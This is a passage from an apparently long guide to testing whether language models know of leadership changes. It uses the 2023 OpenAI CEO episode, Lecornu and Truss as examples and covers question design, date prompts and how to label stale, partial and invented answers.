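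The third date, Wednesday the 29th, is for a separate event, Altman's formal reinstatement, as Metz (2023) reports in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO*. The reinstatement came with a post on OpenAI's website, *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, which contained messages to staff from Altman and Taylor. Altman wrote "I am returning to OpenAI as CEO", in the present tense, eight days after the agreement. He added that Murati would return to her role as chief technology officer, which leaves her exact position during those eight days unclear.

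None of these dates is a mistake, so the timeline should keep them in separate columns. Times are for San Francisco.

| Step | Announced or agreed | Formally in force | Holder afterwards | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 17 November, about midday | 17 November, at once | Murati, interim | OpenAI; Robison |
| Second interim | 19 November, evening | 19 or 20 November | Shear, interim | Robison; Axios |
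| Agreement to return | 21 November, late | no formal act | Altman, by agreement | O'Brien; DW |
| Formal return | 29 November | 29 November | Altman, in full | Metz; Altman and Taylor |

The tester can use this table to choose dates with only one correct answer. Murati held the post for the whole of 18 November and Shear for the whole of 20 November. On 17, 19 and 21 November the situation changed during the day, so it is best to avoid those dates or state a time in the question.

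The tester has to decide who counts as chief executive from 22 to 28 November, when Altman's return had been agreed but did not become formal until the 29th. Altman seems the better answer, because *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* has Shear's term ending on the 21st and none of these sources names anybody else for the following week. But a reply that his return was agreed and not yet formal would also be right. Questions that need a single undisputed answer should use 30 November or later. The tester should write down the rule before the first model answers, to avoid choosing the date that makes a favourite model look better.

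Shear's own account shows why durations are poor evidence for dates. O'Brien quotes him describing about 72 hours of very intense work, but only about 50 hours passed between the news of his appointment on Sunday evening and the agreement late on Tuesday. He may have started before the public knew, or he may have rounded up. Counting back 72 hours from the agreement would put him in office on Saturday, when Murati was in charge.

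It also helps to check how many of the sources are independent. PBS published O'Brien's story, but he wrote it for the Associated Press, whose text many other outlets also carry, so all those copies count as one source. When Phan and Nguyen checked their tables of old and new wards, they found four public versions, two of which were copies of the other two. They compared the two independent versions, which agreed on 10,564 of 10,565 official pairs, and settled the remaining disagreements by checking the official resolutions. A tester could do the same by hand for a few dozen leadership episodes.

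### Did Lecornu stop being prime minister?

On 9 September 2025, the Présidence de la République (2025) announced that Macron had appointed Lecornu prime minister. *France's new PM resigns after criticism of his Cabinet picks* (Tamsut and Rahn, 2025) reported that Lecornu named his cabinet on 5 October and resigned 14 hours later, on 6 October. Macron reappointed Lecornu on 10 October. He was still prime minister on 2 December 2026, according to *French PM takes step towards passing budget without a vote* (The Straits Times, 2026).

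Burke (2025), in *France*, describes Lecornu as back in a position he "had vacated", which implies that nobody was prime minister on 8 October 2025. This reading has some formal support, since Macron had accepted Lecornu's resignation and it took a new decree, on 10 October, to appoint him again. The Président de la République's *Décret du 12 octobre 2025 relatif à la composition du Gouvernement* (2025), which names the new ministers, cites the 10 October decree as its basis.

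The evidence on the other side is stronger. France's Conseil d'Etat, which advises the government on the legality of its bills, considered one on 9 October, in the middle of the gap. Its *Avis sur un projet de loi ratifiant l'ordonnance n° 2025-646* (2025) describes the government as *démissionnaire*, meaning that it had resigned but remained responsible for current business. Such a government in principle loses the power to make regulations or propose laws, but it can still take urgent decisions and keep the administration running.

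One part of the bill ratified an earlier order on immigration rules in French overseas territories, and the order would have lapsed if nobody had submitted the bill by 17 October. The Conseil allowed the resigned government to submit that part but told it to leave the other provisions, which were not urgent, to a successor with full powers. The same opinion uses the term "Premier ministre démissionnaire" for a prime minister who has resigned.

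In a press release on 7 October, the prime minister's office used that term for Lecornu, and a few paragraphs later called him simply "Le Premier ministre" (Hôtel de Matignon, 2025). He was then leading talks with the political parties at Macron's request.

For the purposes of the question "Who is the prime minister of France?", Lecornu never stopped being prime minister, because nobody replaced him and he kept doing part of the job. His powers did change, so the timeline should have three rows for him: full powers from 9 September, current business only from 6 October, and full powers again from 10 October. His case shouldn't count as a reversed change for questions that ask only for a name, because "Lecornu" is the correct answer in all three rows.

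The episode is still useful for questions about what happened. A photo caption in Tamsut and Rahn's article calls his 27 days the shortest stint of any prime minister in modern France. That looked correct on the day, but by 2 December 2026 almost 450 days had passed since his first appointment. A model that learned of the resignation but not the reappointment might well describe him as a former prime minister with a record short term. That answer would be partial, even though it includes no wrong name.

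The same crisis also produced a brief succession that is much easier to score. Lecornu had been minister of the armed forces since 2022. Bruno Le Maire replaced him on 5 October but resigned after a few hours. Lecornu then ran the ministry on an interim basis until Macron's decree of 12 October gave it to Catherine Vautrin. The correct answer for 8 October is therefore Lecornu, as interim minister, and from 13 October it is Vautrin. Le Maire was never in office for a whole day, so a question about him would have to name the event instead of a date.

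### Three more episodes and their dating problems

| Episode | Length | Pattern | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liz Truss, British prime minister, 2022 | 49 days, 6 September to 25 October | A-B-C | the announcement of her resignation (20 October) separately from her departure (25 October) |
| Matt Mullenweg, chief executive of the software company Automattic, September 2026 | about 33 hours | A-B-A | the hour and time zone of each step |
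| Nikol Pashinyan, prime minister of Armenia, August 2026 | a constitutional formality | same person before and after | his capacity, as for Lecornu |

The Truss episode is the easiest of the three and a reasonable template for a good A-B-C item. The only difficulty is the five days between her resignation announcement and Sunak's appointment. On 22 October, "Truss has resigned" and "Truss is prime minister" were both true. ViAdminShift has a similar gap, because Vietnam's parliament adopted the reform on 12 June 2025 and the new provinces began work on 1 July. If a model's training text ends in such a gap, it may include reports of a change that hadn't taken effect.

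Mullenweg's 33-hour absence may not include a usable date, because a period of that length contains a whole calendar day only if it starts at 3 p.m. or later. Local time differs between time zones, so the same absence can cover a full calendar day in one city but not in another. Automattic's staff work from many countries, so the tester has to choose a time zone and state it.

Pashinyan's case fits better among the controls than among the episodes. If a model's answer is that Armenia changed its leader in August 2026, it wrongly counts a procedural step as a change, which is an error worth detecting.

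The two 2026 episodes are too recent, though, for closed-book questions to many models. Anthropic puts the end of Claude Fable 5.1's training data in June 2026, so that model could answer "Mullenweg" or "Pashinyan" only from knowing who was leader before the episode. For now, such episodes are mainly useful for comparison, as events after a model's cutoff, and for testing assistants with search.

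### Reading Wikidata's dates

Wikidata is the obvious source of further episodes. Its entry for a country or company has a separate statement for each leader, to which editors can add start and end times. Each statement also has a rank: preferred, normal or deprecated. Editors often give the current holder the preferred rank, and the simplest kind of query returns only the highest-ranked statements. Such a query for British prime ministers may return the current one but not Truss. To build a timeline, the tester has to request every statement that isn't deprecated, as Hossain and colleagues did.

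The deprecated rank is meant for claims that were wrong from the start. A former leader should keep the normal rank, but editors don't always follow this, so the deprecated statements are worth checking for an intermediate holder whose entry was demoted only because it was out of date.

A missing end time can mean that the person is still in office or that nobody has filled in the field. Hossain and colleagues found two "current" chief executives listed for the GNOME Foundation, a software charity. In another case, a chief executive had an end date in June 2016 but no start date. Their program rejects both kinds of entry, which is safe for a dataset of thousands. A tester with only forty episodes has few to spare, and will usually do better to find the missing date elsewhere.

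Wikidata dates can also look more exact than they are. Editors may enter only a year, and a basic query then returns 1 January of that year. If someone had entered only "2023" for the start and end of Murati's term, the query would return 1 January 2023 for both, ten months before her appointment. Wikidata stores the precision of each date in a separate field, so the tester should check that field and reject anything coarser than a day. Even day-level dates don't include the hour, so two people can both be listed as leader on 17 November 2023.

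Hossain and colleagues allow a 60-day tolerance for imprecise dates. That works when terms last for years, but it is longer than Truss's whole time in office. If her entry were missing, Johnson's departure and Sunak's arrival would be 49 days apart, and a direct handover from Johnson to Sunak would satisfy the rules. All 8,746 of their records pass the automatic checks, but they have not yet finished the human audit of a 200-record sample, so nobody knows how many such errors remain.

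Reversed changes are the hardest to find in Wikidata because editors can enter them in different ways. Sam Altman's time as head of OpenAI could appear as two terms with Murati and Shear between them, two terms with nothing between them, or a single unbroken term from 2019. In the last case, no query on dates will find the episode. Interim status may also be missing, because the start and end fields don't record it. A Wikidata search will therefore find only the reversed changes that editors entered as separate terms, and the tester will have to look for the rest in news archives.

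## Writing and asking the questions

A tester needs several questions per episode. A model that correctly names Rishi Sunak as British prime minister on 1 November 2022 probably learned how the Truss episode ended, but it might still name Johnson for 1 October, or leave Truss out of a list of that year's prime ministers. The tester learns even less from one question about a reversed change, because the same name is correct both before and after the episode.

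The table gives six questions about Truss. The last two columns show the most likely replies of two imaginary models, each with complete information up to the date its training text ends and none after it.

| | Question | Correct answer | Text ends June 2022 | Text ends early October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Who is the prime minister of the United Kingdom? | Andy Burnham, since 20 July 2026 | Johnson | Truss |
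| 2 | Who was the prime minister of the United Kingdom on 1 June 2022? | Boris Johnson | Johnson | Johnson |
| 3 | Who was the prime minister of the United Kingdom on 1 October 2022? | Liz Truss | Johnson | Truss |
| 4 | Who was the prime minister of the United Kingdom on 1 November 2022? | Rishi Sunak | Johnson | Truss |
| 5 | Did the prime minister of the United Kingdom leave office at any time in October 2022? | Yes | No | No |
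| 6 | Name everyone who was prime minister of the United Kingdom at any time in 2022, in order. | Johnson, Truss, Sunak | Johnson | Johnson, Truss |

The answer to question 1 can change at any time, so the tester has to look it up on the day. Burnham replaced Keir Starmer in July (WXXI News, *Andy Burnham becomes U.K. prime minister*, 2026) and was still in office in late October (Petrov, *UK Politics Explained, Who Holds Power in 2026*, 2026). Few models have training text that recent. A closed-book answer of "Starmer" is wrong, but it is some evidence that the model's training text includes material from well after Truss's time as prime minister. "Truss" would be a much more surprising answer.

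Question 2 checks that the model knows the office and can handle a dated question at all. Question 3 is the only one of the four "who" questions to which "Truss" is the right answer. Question 5 asks about the change itself, which is essential for a reversed change without a stand-in, where questions 2 to 4 all have the same answer. Question 6 doesn't require the model to know any exact dates. If a model answers "Truss" to question 4 but lists all three names in question 6, it has learned of Sunak's succession but not exactly when it happened. (The months in Newsbeast's *Το βαλς των πρωθυπουργών στη Βρετανία εδώ και μία δεκαετία*, a Greek overview of recent British premierships, confirm the list.)

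For OpenAI, the tester would ask question 3 twice, for 18 November 2023 (Murati) and 20 November (Shear), and question 5 about November 2023.

### What year does an undated question refer to?

People rarely put a date in such a question, so question 1 is the best guide to the answers users get, though it doesn't reliably show what the model knows. Phan and Nguyen point out that plain questions about the Vietnamese reform would make most models that know of it look outdated, while questions that mention the reform would overstate the accuracy of the answers users get.

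The word "is" causes part of the difficulty, because it refers to the present and a model has no clock. Van Adrichem and colleagues compared two ways of finding out which year a model treats as current. They used the verb-tense test that they also used to estimate training cutoffs, and they asked for the year directly with ten prompts such as "Write a story about the current year." Before instruction training, the smaller OLMo 2 model's answers to the direct prompts averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. Afterwards, it gave 2023 on all ten.

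The stated year was easy to change. When the researchers added a fixed number to every four-digit number in the instruction-training text, the stated year moved by about the same amount. One model gave the year as 2223, though its verb tenses still matched 2022. The researchers also put "The current year is …" in the system prompt, the block of instructions that precedes a user's question, and tried 351 years. A model trained with such a line stated the right year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time.

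Neither test shows whom a model will name as prime minister. An appendix to the study comes closer, with prompts for the most recent instance of 18 recurring things, including the most recently appointed UK prime minister, in three wordings each. The base models gave an answer that was current in 2023 for 4% of the prompts and a real but older one for 81%. After instruction training, the models declined 54% of the prompts and gave a current answer to 25%. Their answers also pointed to different years for different facts, so a tester can't ask a model what year it is and work out from the reply which leader it should name. These models have only 1 and 7 billion parameters, though, and larger ones may be more consistent.

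### Stating today's date

A tester can remove the ambiguity by giving the date, but its position affects the answers. Phan and Nguyen tried several positions, using 80 old addresses that did not include the province. With today's date in the system prompt and reasoning switched off, ten of twelve models still gave only the old province in 68–100% of their answers. Adding an "as of" phrase to the question lowered that share for all eight models they compared, though for one the drop was within the margin of error. GPT-6's share fell by 74 percentage points. With the phrase and reasoning switched on, seven of eight models never gave only the old province.

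This suggests adding a second version of question 1: "As of 5 December 2026, who is the prime minister of the United Kingdom?" If the two versions get different answers, the model has probably learned a newer name that it doesn't give by default. A tester who wants to imitate a product that puts the date in the system prompt can add a third version that does the same.

An added phrase can change answers for reasons unrelated to time. In one set of questions, Claude Opus 5.5 put the new province first in 65% of its answers without a filler phrase and 92% with one. In another set, filler made little difference. A tester who adds a date should also try a neutral phrase in the same position.

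Some providers insert a date, so the tester may also be giving the model one without knowing it. Phan and Nguyen used GPT-5.5 through a reseller, and it gave the correct date in all seven of their checks, although they had not supplied it. The tester can easily find out by asking "What is today's date?" a few times through the same service.

### Telling the model to answer from the past

A tester could tell the model that the date is 1 October 2022 and ask who is prime minister, instead of asking who was prime minister on that date. Similarly, telling a new model to ignore everything after October 2023 and then asking about OpenAI might make it a stand-in for an old model.

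Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, gave three models an artificial knowledge cutoff and asked questions whose answers had changed after the cutoff date, such as who was US president. Each question had two options, and a trial succeeded if the cutoff made the model switch its answer. The average success rate was about 82.5%. The researchers also asked the models to define, in their own words, terms that had gained a new meaning, such as "TikTok". In about 70.0% of cases, the cutoff moved the definition closer to the older meaning.

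The success rate was only about 19.2% on two-option questions where the model had to ignore an event that the question didn't mention. For instance, if the cutoff is 2018, the answer for the year of the Tokyo Olympics should be 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them to 2021 came after the cutoff. Reasoning models did much better. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70–72% of these questions, compared with 13–15% for DeepSeek-V3.

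In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to improve on this by having the model write two short sentences before its answer. The first restates the cutoff, and the second recalls relevant facts with their years. The table shows the percentage of successes, counting the questions about indirect effects only if the model chose the right answer.

| Model | Direct facts, plain instruction | Direct facts, with recall | Indirect effects, plain instruction | Indirect effects, with recall |
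|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.1 | 80.3 | 39.0 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4o | 64.7 | 74.3 | 50.5 | 66.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.7 | 78.8 | 61.6 | 70.2 |

They also asked Llama whether each of 900 historical events had "ever occurred", with cutoffs from zero to nine years before the event. Recall raised the average from 72.0% to 89.5%. However, the right answer was "No" for every cutoff, so a model that answered "No" whenever the question included a cutoff would have scored 100%.

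The results also depend heavily on which questions the researchers keep. With the same plain instruction, GPT-4o succeeded on 85.5% of the direct facts in Gao and colleagues' test but on only 64.7% in the test by Asai and colleagues, who kept only the questions that all their models could answer without a cutoff.

Newer models may follow such instructions better. With no date, Claude Opus 5.5 gave only the old province in 6% of its answers to one set of Phan and Nguyen's questions. When the system prompt set the date to 1 January 2025, six months before the reform, it gave only the old province in at least 80%. But nobody seems to have tested whether this method lets a model distinguish dates as close as 16 and 18 November 2023. For questions 2 to 4, the past tense and a plain date are safer, since a wrong answer then can't come from failing to follow an instruction about the current date.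 An artificial cutoff is also a weak substitute for a model whose training ended before the episode.

### Free answers or multiple choice

The format of a question can change the result as much as its date. In *When Facts Change*, Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called evolveQA from dated announcements about Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and from World Health Organization reports on disease outbreaks. A typical question asks how many regions have a certain Amazon service, a number that rose from four to five to seven. The correct answer is the latest one before the model's cutoff. Each question is written in open-ended form, as multiple choice and as a pair of yes/no questions.

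The 12 models got 12–51% of the free-answer questions and 53–76% of the multiple-choice ones right, depending on the model and the subject. Between 23% and 55% of the free answers were outdated. When models had given an outdated free answer to a question, they picked the current answer in its multiple-choice version an average of 45% of the time in the Amazon set, 41% in the Microsoft set and 32% in the outbreak set.

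Nakshatri and colleagues conclude that the models often hold the current fact but fail to recall it. That fits the finding that a date prefix can bring out a newer office holder, but some of these successes must be luck. Guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time, and 32% isn't far above that. A date hint also changed accuracy here by less than five points in either direction. The hint was a random date before the model's cutoff, so it may have been less helpful than the dates in the Vietnamese study.

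Multiple-choice questions are harder when a wrong option used to be correct. GPT-4.1-mini answered 63% of all the Amazon questions correctly, but 48% of those where a newer fact had replaced an older one and the older one was among the options. Question 4 would be of this kind, with Johnson and Truss listed alongside Sunak.

Free answers are better for the main test, because multiple choice gives Truss's name to a model that might never have produced it. Multiple choice also keeps the tester from seeing invented answers, since the model can only pick from the names listed. But multiple choice works well as a follow-up. If a model answers question 4 with "Truss", the tester can repeat the question in new conversations, with Johnson, Truss, Sunak and Jeremy Hunt as options in a different order each time. A model that keeps choosing Sunak probably learned of the second handover.

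### Asking about the office or the person

All six questions name the office and ask for the person. The tester could instead name the person and ask for the office, as in "What office did Liz Truss hold on 1 October 2022?" This may reveal knowledge that is too weak to show up otherwise, particularly of a stand-in whose name appeared mostly in a few days of news. But the model then doesn't have to recall the name, and anybody who has heard of Truss could guess the office.

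A more open question gives the model fewer hints. If the tester asks "What is Emmett Shear known for?" and the reply mentions that he briefly ran OpenAI, the model has produced both the company and the role by itself. A reply that mentions only Twitch, which he co-founded, is only weak evidence that the model doesn't know this, because a short answer has to leave things out. Such questions are useful extras when testing for stand-in leaders, but their answers are hard to tally.

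### Questions that plant the answer

The question "Who became prime minister after Liz Truss resigned?" reveals that Truss held the office and left it, so a model that had never learned of her resignation could still guess the answer, Rishi Sunak.

Phan and Nguyen found this effect in models that lacked information about the Vietnamese reform. When the question mentioned a reorganisation, MiniMax-M3 gave the correct new province 43% of the time, up from 0%, presumably by guessing a plausible neighbour. When the question included only a date, which doesn't reveal that anything changed, this model and two similar ones were correct no more than 8% of the time.

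The same hint can also make a model report changes that never happened. Claude Haiku 5.5 answered 99% of one group of questions about unchanged places correctly, but only 33% once the question mentioned the reorganisation. Even adding a date to the question led Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 to place some unchanged wards in a neighbouring province.

Testers can check the answers by asking the same question about leaders who never left. Question 5 needs this check most, because some models tend to say "yes". On evolveQA's questions about unchanging facts, Gemma 3 4B agreed with about 81% of the statements it should have accepted and about 63% of those it should have rejected. A tester who asked only about leaders who had left would have recorded 81%, even though the model hardly distinguished between the two kinds of statement.

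These versions of the questions would serve as controls:

- "Did the prime minister of the United Kingdom leave office at any time in October 2023?" Sunak was in office throughout, so the answer is no.
- "Did Satya Nadella leave office as chief executive of Microsoft at any time in November 2023?" This matches a question about Altman in the same month.
- "Did Sam Altman leave office as chief executive of OpenAI at any time in October 2023?" A "yes" here would suggest that the model connects Altman with a removal but can't date it.
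- "Name everyone who was prime minister of the United Kingdom at any time in 2023, in order." The word "everyone" hints at several names, but only Sunak's is right.

Nakshatri and colleagues give credit on yes/no questions only when a model answers both questions in a pair correctly. The tester can do the same by pairing each episode with a control.

### Permitting "I don't know"

If the instructions allow the model to say "I don't know", fewer of its answers should be guesses, so an invented name is more informative. But a model may also decline when it knows the answer, as some do because of their training when a question concerns recent events. Partial knowledge could be the most likely to be missed. A model that has learned only a little about Truss's term might name her only if it had to answer.

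The best approach is probably to ask each question twice, in separate conversations, once adding "If you don't know, say so" and once adding "Give your best guess even if you are unsure". A name that the model gives only when told to guess is weak evidence of knowledge, and the tester should record it separately.

Many tests also tell the model to reply with only a name, which makes scoring easier. In an A-B-A episode, though, the reply "Sam Altman" doesn't show whether the model knows about the episode. The instructions should leave room for a sentence or two, so that the model can give a reply such as "Sam Altman, who returned in November 2023 after the board removed him."

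### Separate conversations and repeated questions

Each question needs its own conversation. The list in question 6 contains the answers to questions 2 to 4, and a model that has just named Truss for 1 October may name her again for 1 November only because that matches its previous answer. The recall experiments confirm that what a model has just written affects its next answer. With GPT-4o, restating the cutoff in one sentence raised success on direct facts from 64.7% to 73.5%. The tester should also switch off any feature that carries information from one conversation to the next.

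A model can answer the same question differently on different attempts. Phan and Nguyen asked four models 80 questions three times each. Two of the models usually gave the same kind of answer every time, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on only 56% of the undated questions. The overall percentages varied by up to 10 points between runs. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero can reduce the variation, but the newer Claude models don't accept that setting.

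If a model answers question 4 with "Truss" 30% of the time, a tester who asks once has a 70% chance of missing this. Asking ten times reduces that chance to about 3% (0.7¹⁰), but the tester's estimate of the 30% rate will still be rough, since "Truss" could easily appear anywhere from one to five times.

It is better to split the ten attempts between two or three phrasings, as long as every model gets the same ones, because repeating one phrasing can't show whether the answer depends on it. The system prompt must also stay the same, because in the Vietnamese study, adding "you are a helpful assistant" changed some results by up to 45 points. Forty episodes, six questions and ten attempts give 2,400 replies per model, or about twice as many with one control for each episode.

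## Telling stale, partial and invented answers apart

A model asked who led OpenAI on 1 December 2023 might reply "Mira Murati", "The board fired Sam Altman that November" or "As of my last update, Sam Altman". A tester has to label thousands of replies like these, and needs rules written in advance so that a second person working separately would assign the same labels.

### The sorting procedure

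1. Write down the claim that answers the question: the name, the capacity if the reply gives one (such as interim), and any date that the model attached. If the reply makes no such claim, label it declined.
2. Match the name to a person in the timeline, allowing for nicknames, missing accents and reversed name order.
3. Set the question's date aside and find the dates on which "this person holds the office" was true.
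4. Label the reply correct if those dates include the one asked about. Otherwise label it stale if the person held the office before the episode, partial if only during it, and invented if never.
5. Read the rest of the reply and note any false statement, without changing the label.

Step 3 leaves out the date because a tester who judged the whole dated sentence would count every stale answer as invented. For example, "Boris Johnson was prime minister on 1 November 2022" was never true, although he had been prime minister earlier that year. Similarly, Li and colleagues class as outdated a reply that France won the 2022 World Cup 4–2, which was the score of the 2018 final. France never won in 2022, but the reply is outdated because they had been world champions for the previous four years.

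They also automated steps like 1 and 5. GPT-4 extracted the factual statements from each reply and then judged them all together, because some, such as "He returned five days later", made sense only alongside others. GPT-4's judgments matched those of human labellers 91.5–94.7% of the time, depending on the subject.

Programs do step 2 well when a reply contains a name. Hossain and colleagues checked 128 replies by hand and found that their program had correctly recognised the old and new holders in practically all of them. Its accuracy fell to about 90% when it also had to distinguish replies that named somebody else from replies that only described the office. A bug in an earlier version recorded all of Mistral's replies as empty because each began with a blank line. Testers should therefore read some raw replies before trusting any totals.

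A surname alone can also be ambiguous. Elbadry and colleagues try an exact match, then looser ones such as the last name alone, and treat an ambiguous match as no match. Under that rule, the answer "Bush" for president of the United States would count as a fabricated name because it fits two presidents. A person labelling the reply can often tell which president it refers to, and should otherwise mark it unresolved. Their rule for refusals is better. A reply counts as a refusal only if it contains no name from the timeline, so "I can't be certain, but I think it was Liz Truss" counts as "Truss".

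One sort of error fits none of the five labels. If a model answers "Rishi Sunak" for 1 October 2022, it names someone who took office three weeks later. The tester should record this as a later holder, since it suggests that the model has information about the handover but gets the date wrong.

### Replies that need a ruling

The replies in this table all answer the question "Who was the chief executive of OpenAI on 1 December 2023?"

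| Reply | Label | Also record |
|---|---|---|
| "Mira Murati, the permanent chief executive" | partial | wrong capacity |
| "The board removed Sam Altman in November" | partial | no holder named |
| "Sam Altman or Mira Murati" | unresolved | both names |
| "Sam Altman, who returned after a court ruling" | correct | invented reason |
| "As of October 2023, Sam Altman" | correct | dated to before the episode |

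Murati was only ever interim chief executive, and OpenAI announced when it appointed her that it was looking for a permanent successor. For 18 November, the same reply would have the right name but the wrong capacity, so it would be labelled "correct" and keep the note about capacity. A reply that gives only her name contains no error about capacity.

The reply about Altman's removal doesn't name a chief executive, but it implies that he no longer had the job, which was true only during the episode. Robison opened her 17 November article with much the same statement. "Altman left to run an AI team at Microsoft" is also partial, because Microsoft announced that plan on 20 November but he went back to OpenAI instead.

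However, the ruling depends on the question. If the tester asks whether the chief executive left office in November 2023, "Yes, the board removed him" is correct. It omits his return, but the tester didn't ask about that. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) sensibly counts an incomplete answer as a hallucination only if it contradicts the reference answer or includes a specific false claim.

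An automatic matcher can wrongly credit a reply that gives more than one name. Hossain and colleagues count a match if any accepted form of the right name appears anywhere in the reply. One of their models answered with a lettered list of Jeremy Corbyn, Ed Miliband and Nick Clegg (twice), and a list like that could be marked correct by luck. *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) gave credit only for a definite answer that nothing else in the reply contradicted. A reply such as "Murati, then Shear, then Altman again by the 22nd" passes that test because it implies a single answer for 1 December, Altman. "Altman or Murati" doesn't pass, and the tester should leave it unresolved instead of picking the more convenient name.

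Models often name the right leader but get the details wrong. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs*, checked the dates in a model's explanation as well as its answer. In one of their examples, a model names the right king of Sweden but gets the start of his reign wrong. On average, 21.7% of correct answers came with false dates. These details matter more when a change of leader is reversed, because the name alone is weak evidence. The tester can check dates against the timeline, but has to add the officially stated reason for each departure by hand.

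Vu and colleagues marked every reply in two ways. For the relaxed mark, they considered only the main answer, while for the strict mark they failed a reply for any false or outdated detail. The best relaxed score among their models was 46.4% and the best strict score was 32.0%. A tester who keeps the label separate from the note in step 5 can compute both scores later.

An answer that opened with "As of my knowledge cutoff" passed the strict mark only if the fact had clearly not changed since. That rule is reasonable for users, who want to know who is in charge now, but the attached date is useful evidence for a tester working out what a model knows. "As of October 2023, Sam Altman" is much more informative than "Sam Altman", because it suggests that the model has no information from November. "As of June 2022, Boris Johnson" is stale for 1 November, but it is true for the date it gives,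 and that date warns the reader that the answer may be out of date.

The date attached to an answer can be false. For example, a ChatGPT reply to Semafor dated Elon Musk's leadership of Twitter to 2021. The tester should check such a reply against both the date in the question and the date in the answer.

### Other people's categories

Researchers have separated outdated answers from other errors since at least January 2024, when Li and colleagues divided factual hallucinations into six types: wrong entities, wrong relations, incomplete lists, outdated facts, overclaiming and unverifiable statements. Their incomplete type, which would cover a list of the UK's prime ministers in 2022 that left out Truss, is different from a partial answer.

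Elbadry and colleagues use five main categories, which depend on the model's cutoff. They call a fact drifted if the correct holder took office after the cutoff. The examples come from Llama 2, which has a cutoff of September 2022.

| Category | Whom the model names | Drifted? | Example (correct answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | the right holder | no | Bank of England, 2014: Carney |
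| Anachronism | someone whose tenure ended before the cutoff | no | owner of Dynabook, 2020: Toshiba (Sharp) |
| Stale recall | someone whose tenure ended before the cutoff | yes | coach of Paris Saint-Germain, 2026: Tuchel (Luis Enrique) |
| Obsolete-current | the holder at the cutoff, since replaced | yes | governor of Pennsylvania, 2024: Wolf (Shapiro) |
| Confabulation | nobody in the timeline | yes | coach of NK Lokomotiva, 2026: Bilić (Jelavić) |

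The paper's main text defines stale recall loosely. One passage describes it as naming a past holder after the cutoff, and another as naming someone who "was correct during training", which sounds like the obsolete-current category. The appendix gives the exact rule, which matches the table, and the examples follow it. Thomas Tuchel left Paris in December 2020, well before the cutoff, while Tom Wolf was governor until January 2023. So a name that was correct when training ended does not count as stale recall in this scheme, although most people would call it stale.

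These categories suit a study of how models represent outdated facts, and the researchers used them to train a detector that reads a model's internal activity. The categories don't work for short episodes. The researchers' questions name only a year, and the same rule would be hard to apply to the question about 1 November 2022, because Llama 2's cutoff is given only as a month, September 2022, and Truss took office on the 6th of that month.

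| Reply | Label by episode | Llama 2, cutoff taken as 1 September 2022 | Llama 2, cutoff taken as 30 September 2022 | Mistral, cutoff September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson | stale | obsolete-current | stale recall | anachronism |
| Truss | partial | no rule applies | obsolete-current | anachronism |

Moving the cutoff by 29 days changes both labels, although the model and its replies stay the same. For Mistral, the two replies get the same label. Labels that depend only on the episode avoid this, and the tester can still use the cutoff afterwards to explain the results.

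### When the timeline omits a stand-in

Elbadry and colleagues tested six models and classed 2,139 of their 2,989 wrong answers about drifted facts (72%) as confabulations. The models are small, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and many of the questions concern football coaches, so many of these answers were probably guesses. But the category includes every name that the program couldn't match. If a caretaker coach is missing from Wikidata, an answer that names him gets the same label as an invented name.

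For OpenAI the damage would be worse. Suppose the tester copied a timeline in which Altman led the company without a break.

| Date asked about | Reply | Label with the full timeline | Label without Murati and Shear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2023 | Murati | correct | invented |
| 18 November 2023 | Altman | stale | correct |
| 1 December 2023 | Murati | partial | invented |

A model that had learned about the whole episode would appear to be inventing names, while one that had never heard of it would get full marks.

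*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* offers the right principle here too, that an answer isn't a hallucination just because it is missing from the reference. Before an answer is labeled "invented", someone should search the news for the name together with the office. Names that several models give for the same date deserve the most attention, because unrelated models are unlikely to invent the same person. They might still share a mistake, such as naming a politician the press had expected to get the job.

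It also helps to have people do only steps 1 and 2, recording whom each reply names, and let a program assign the label from the timeline. If the tester later finds that the timeline is missing a stand-in, they can add one row and rerun the program instead of having people reread 2,400 replies.

### How much a right name proves

Even with a perfect timeline, the label "correct" means little when the leader has returned. The following numbers are made up, but they show how little. Before asking anything, the tester thinks that a model knows the whole OpenAI story with probability 0.6, nothing of it with probability 0.3, and only the departure with probability 0.1. When asked about December 2023, a model in each of these states answers "Altman" with probability 0.98, 0.98 and 0.2. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model which answers "Altman" knows the whole story is

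(0.6 × 0.98) ÷ (0.6 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.588 ÷ 0.902 ≈ 0.65.

So a correct answer has moved the tester only from 0.60 to 0.65.

The tester then asks, in a new conversation, whether Altman ever left the company and came back, and what happened. A model gives a full account with probability 0.95 if it knows the whole story, 0.1 if it knows only the departure, and 0.05 if it knows nothing.

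| What the model knows | Before any answer | After "Altman" | …and a full account | …and no full account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole story | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.09 |
| Nothing of it | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.85 |
| Only the departure | 0.10 | 0.02 | under 0.01 | 0.06 |

Almost all the evidence comes from the follow-up question, whichever way the model answers it. But its weight depends heavily on the 0.05, the assumed chance that a model without the whole story gives a passable account. The question reveals that Altman may have left and returned, so a model that tends to agree could say yes and add a plausible sentence. If models without the whole story gave a passable account half the time, the 0.97 would drop to 0.78. A full account should therefore include something the question didn't supply, such as the month or the name of a stand-in.

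The calculation also assumes that the two answers are independent for a model in a given state. Collecting them in separate conversations makes this more plausible but does not guarantee it.

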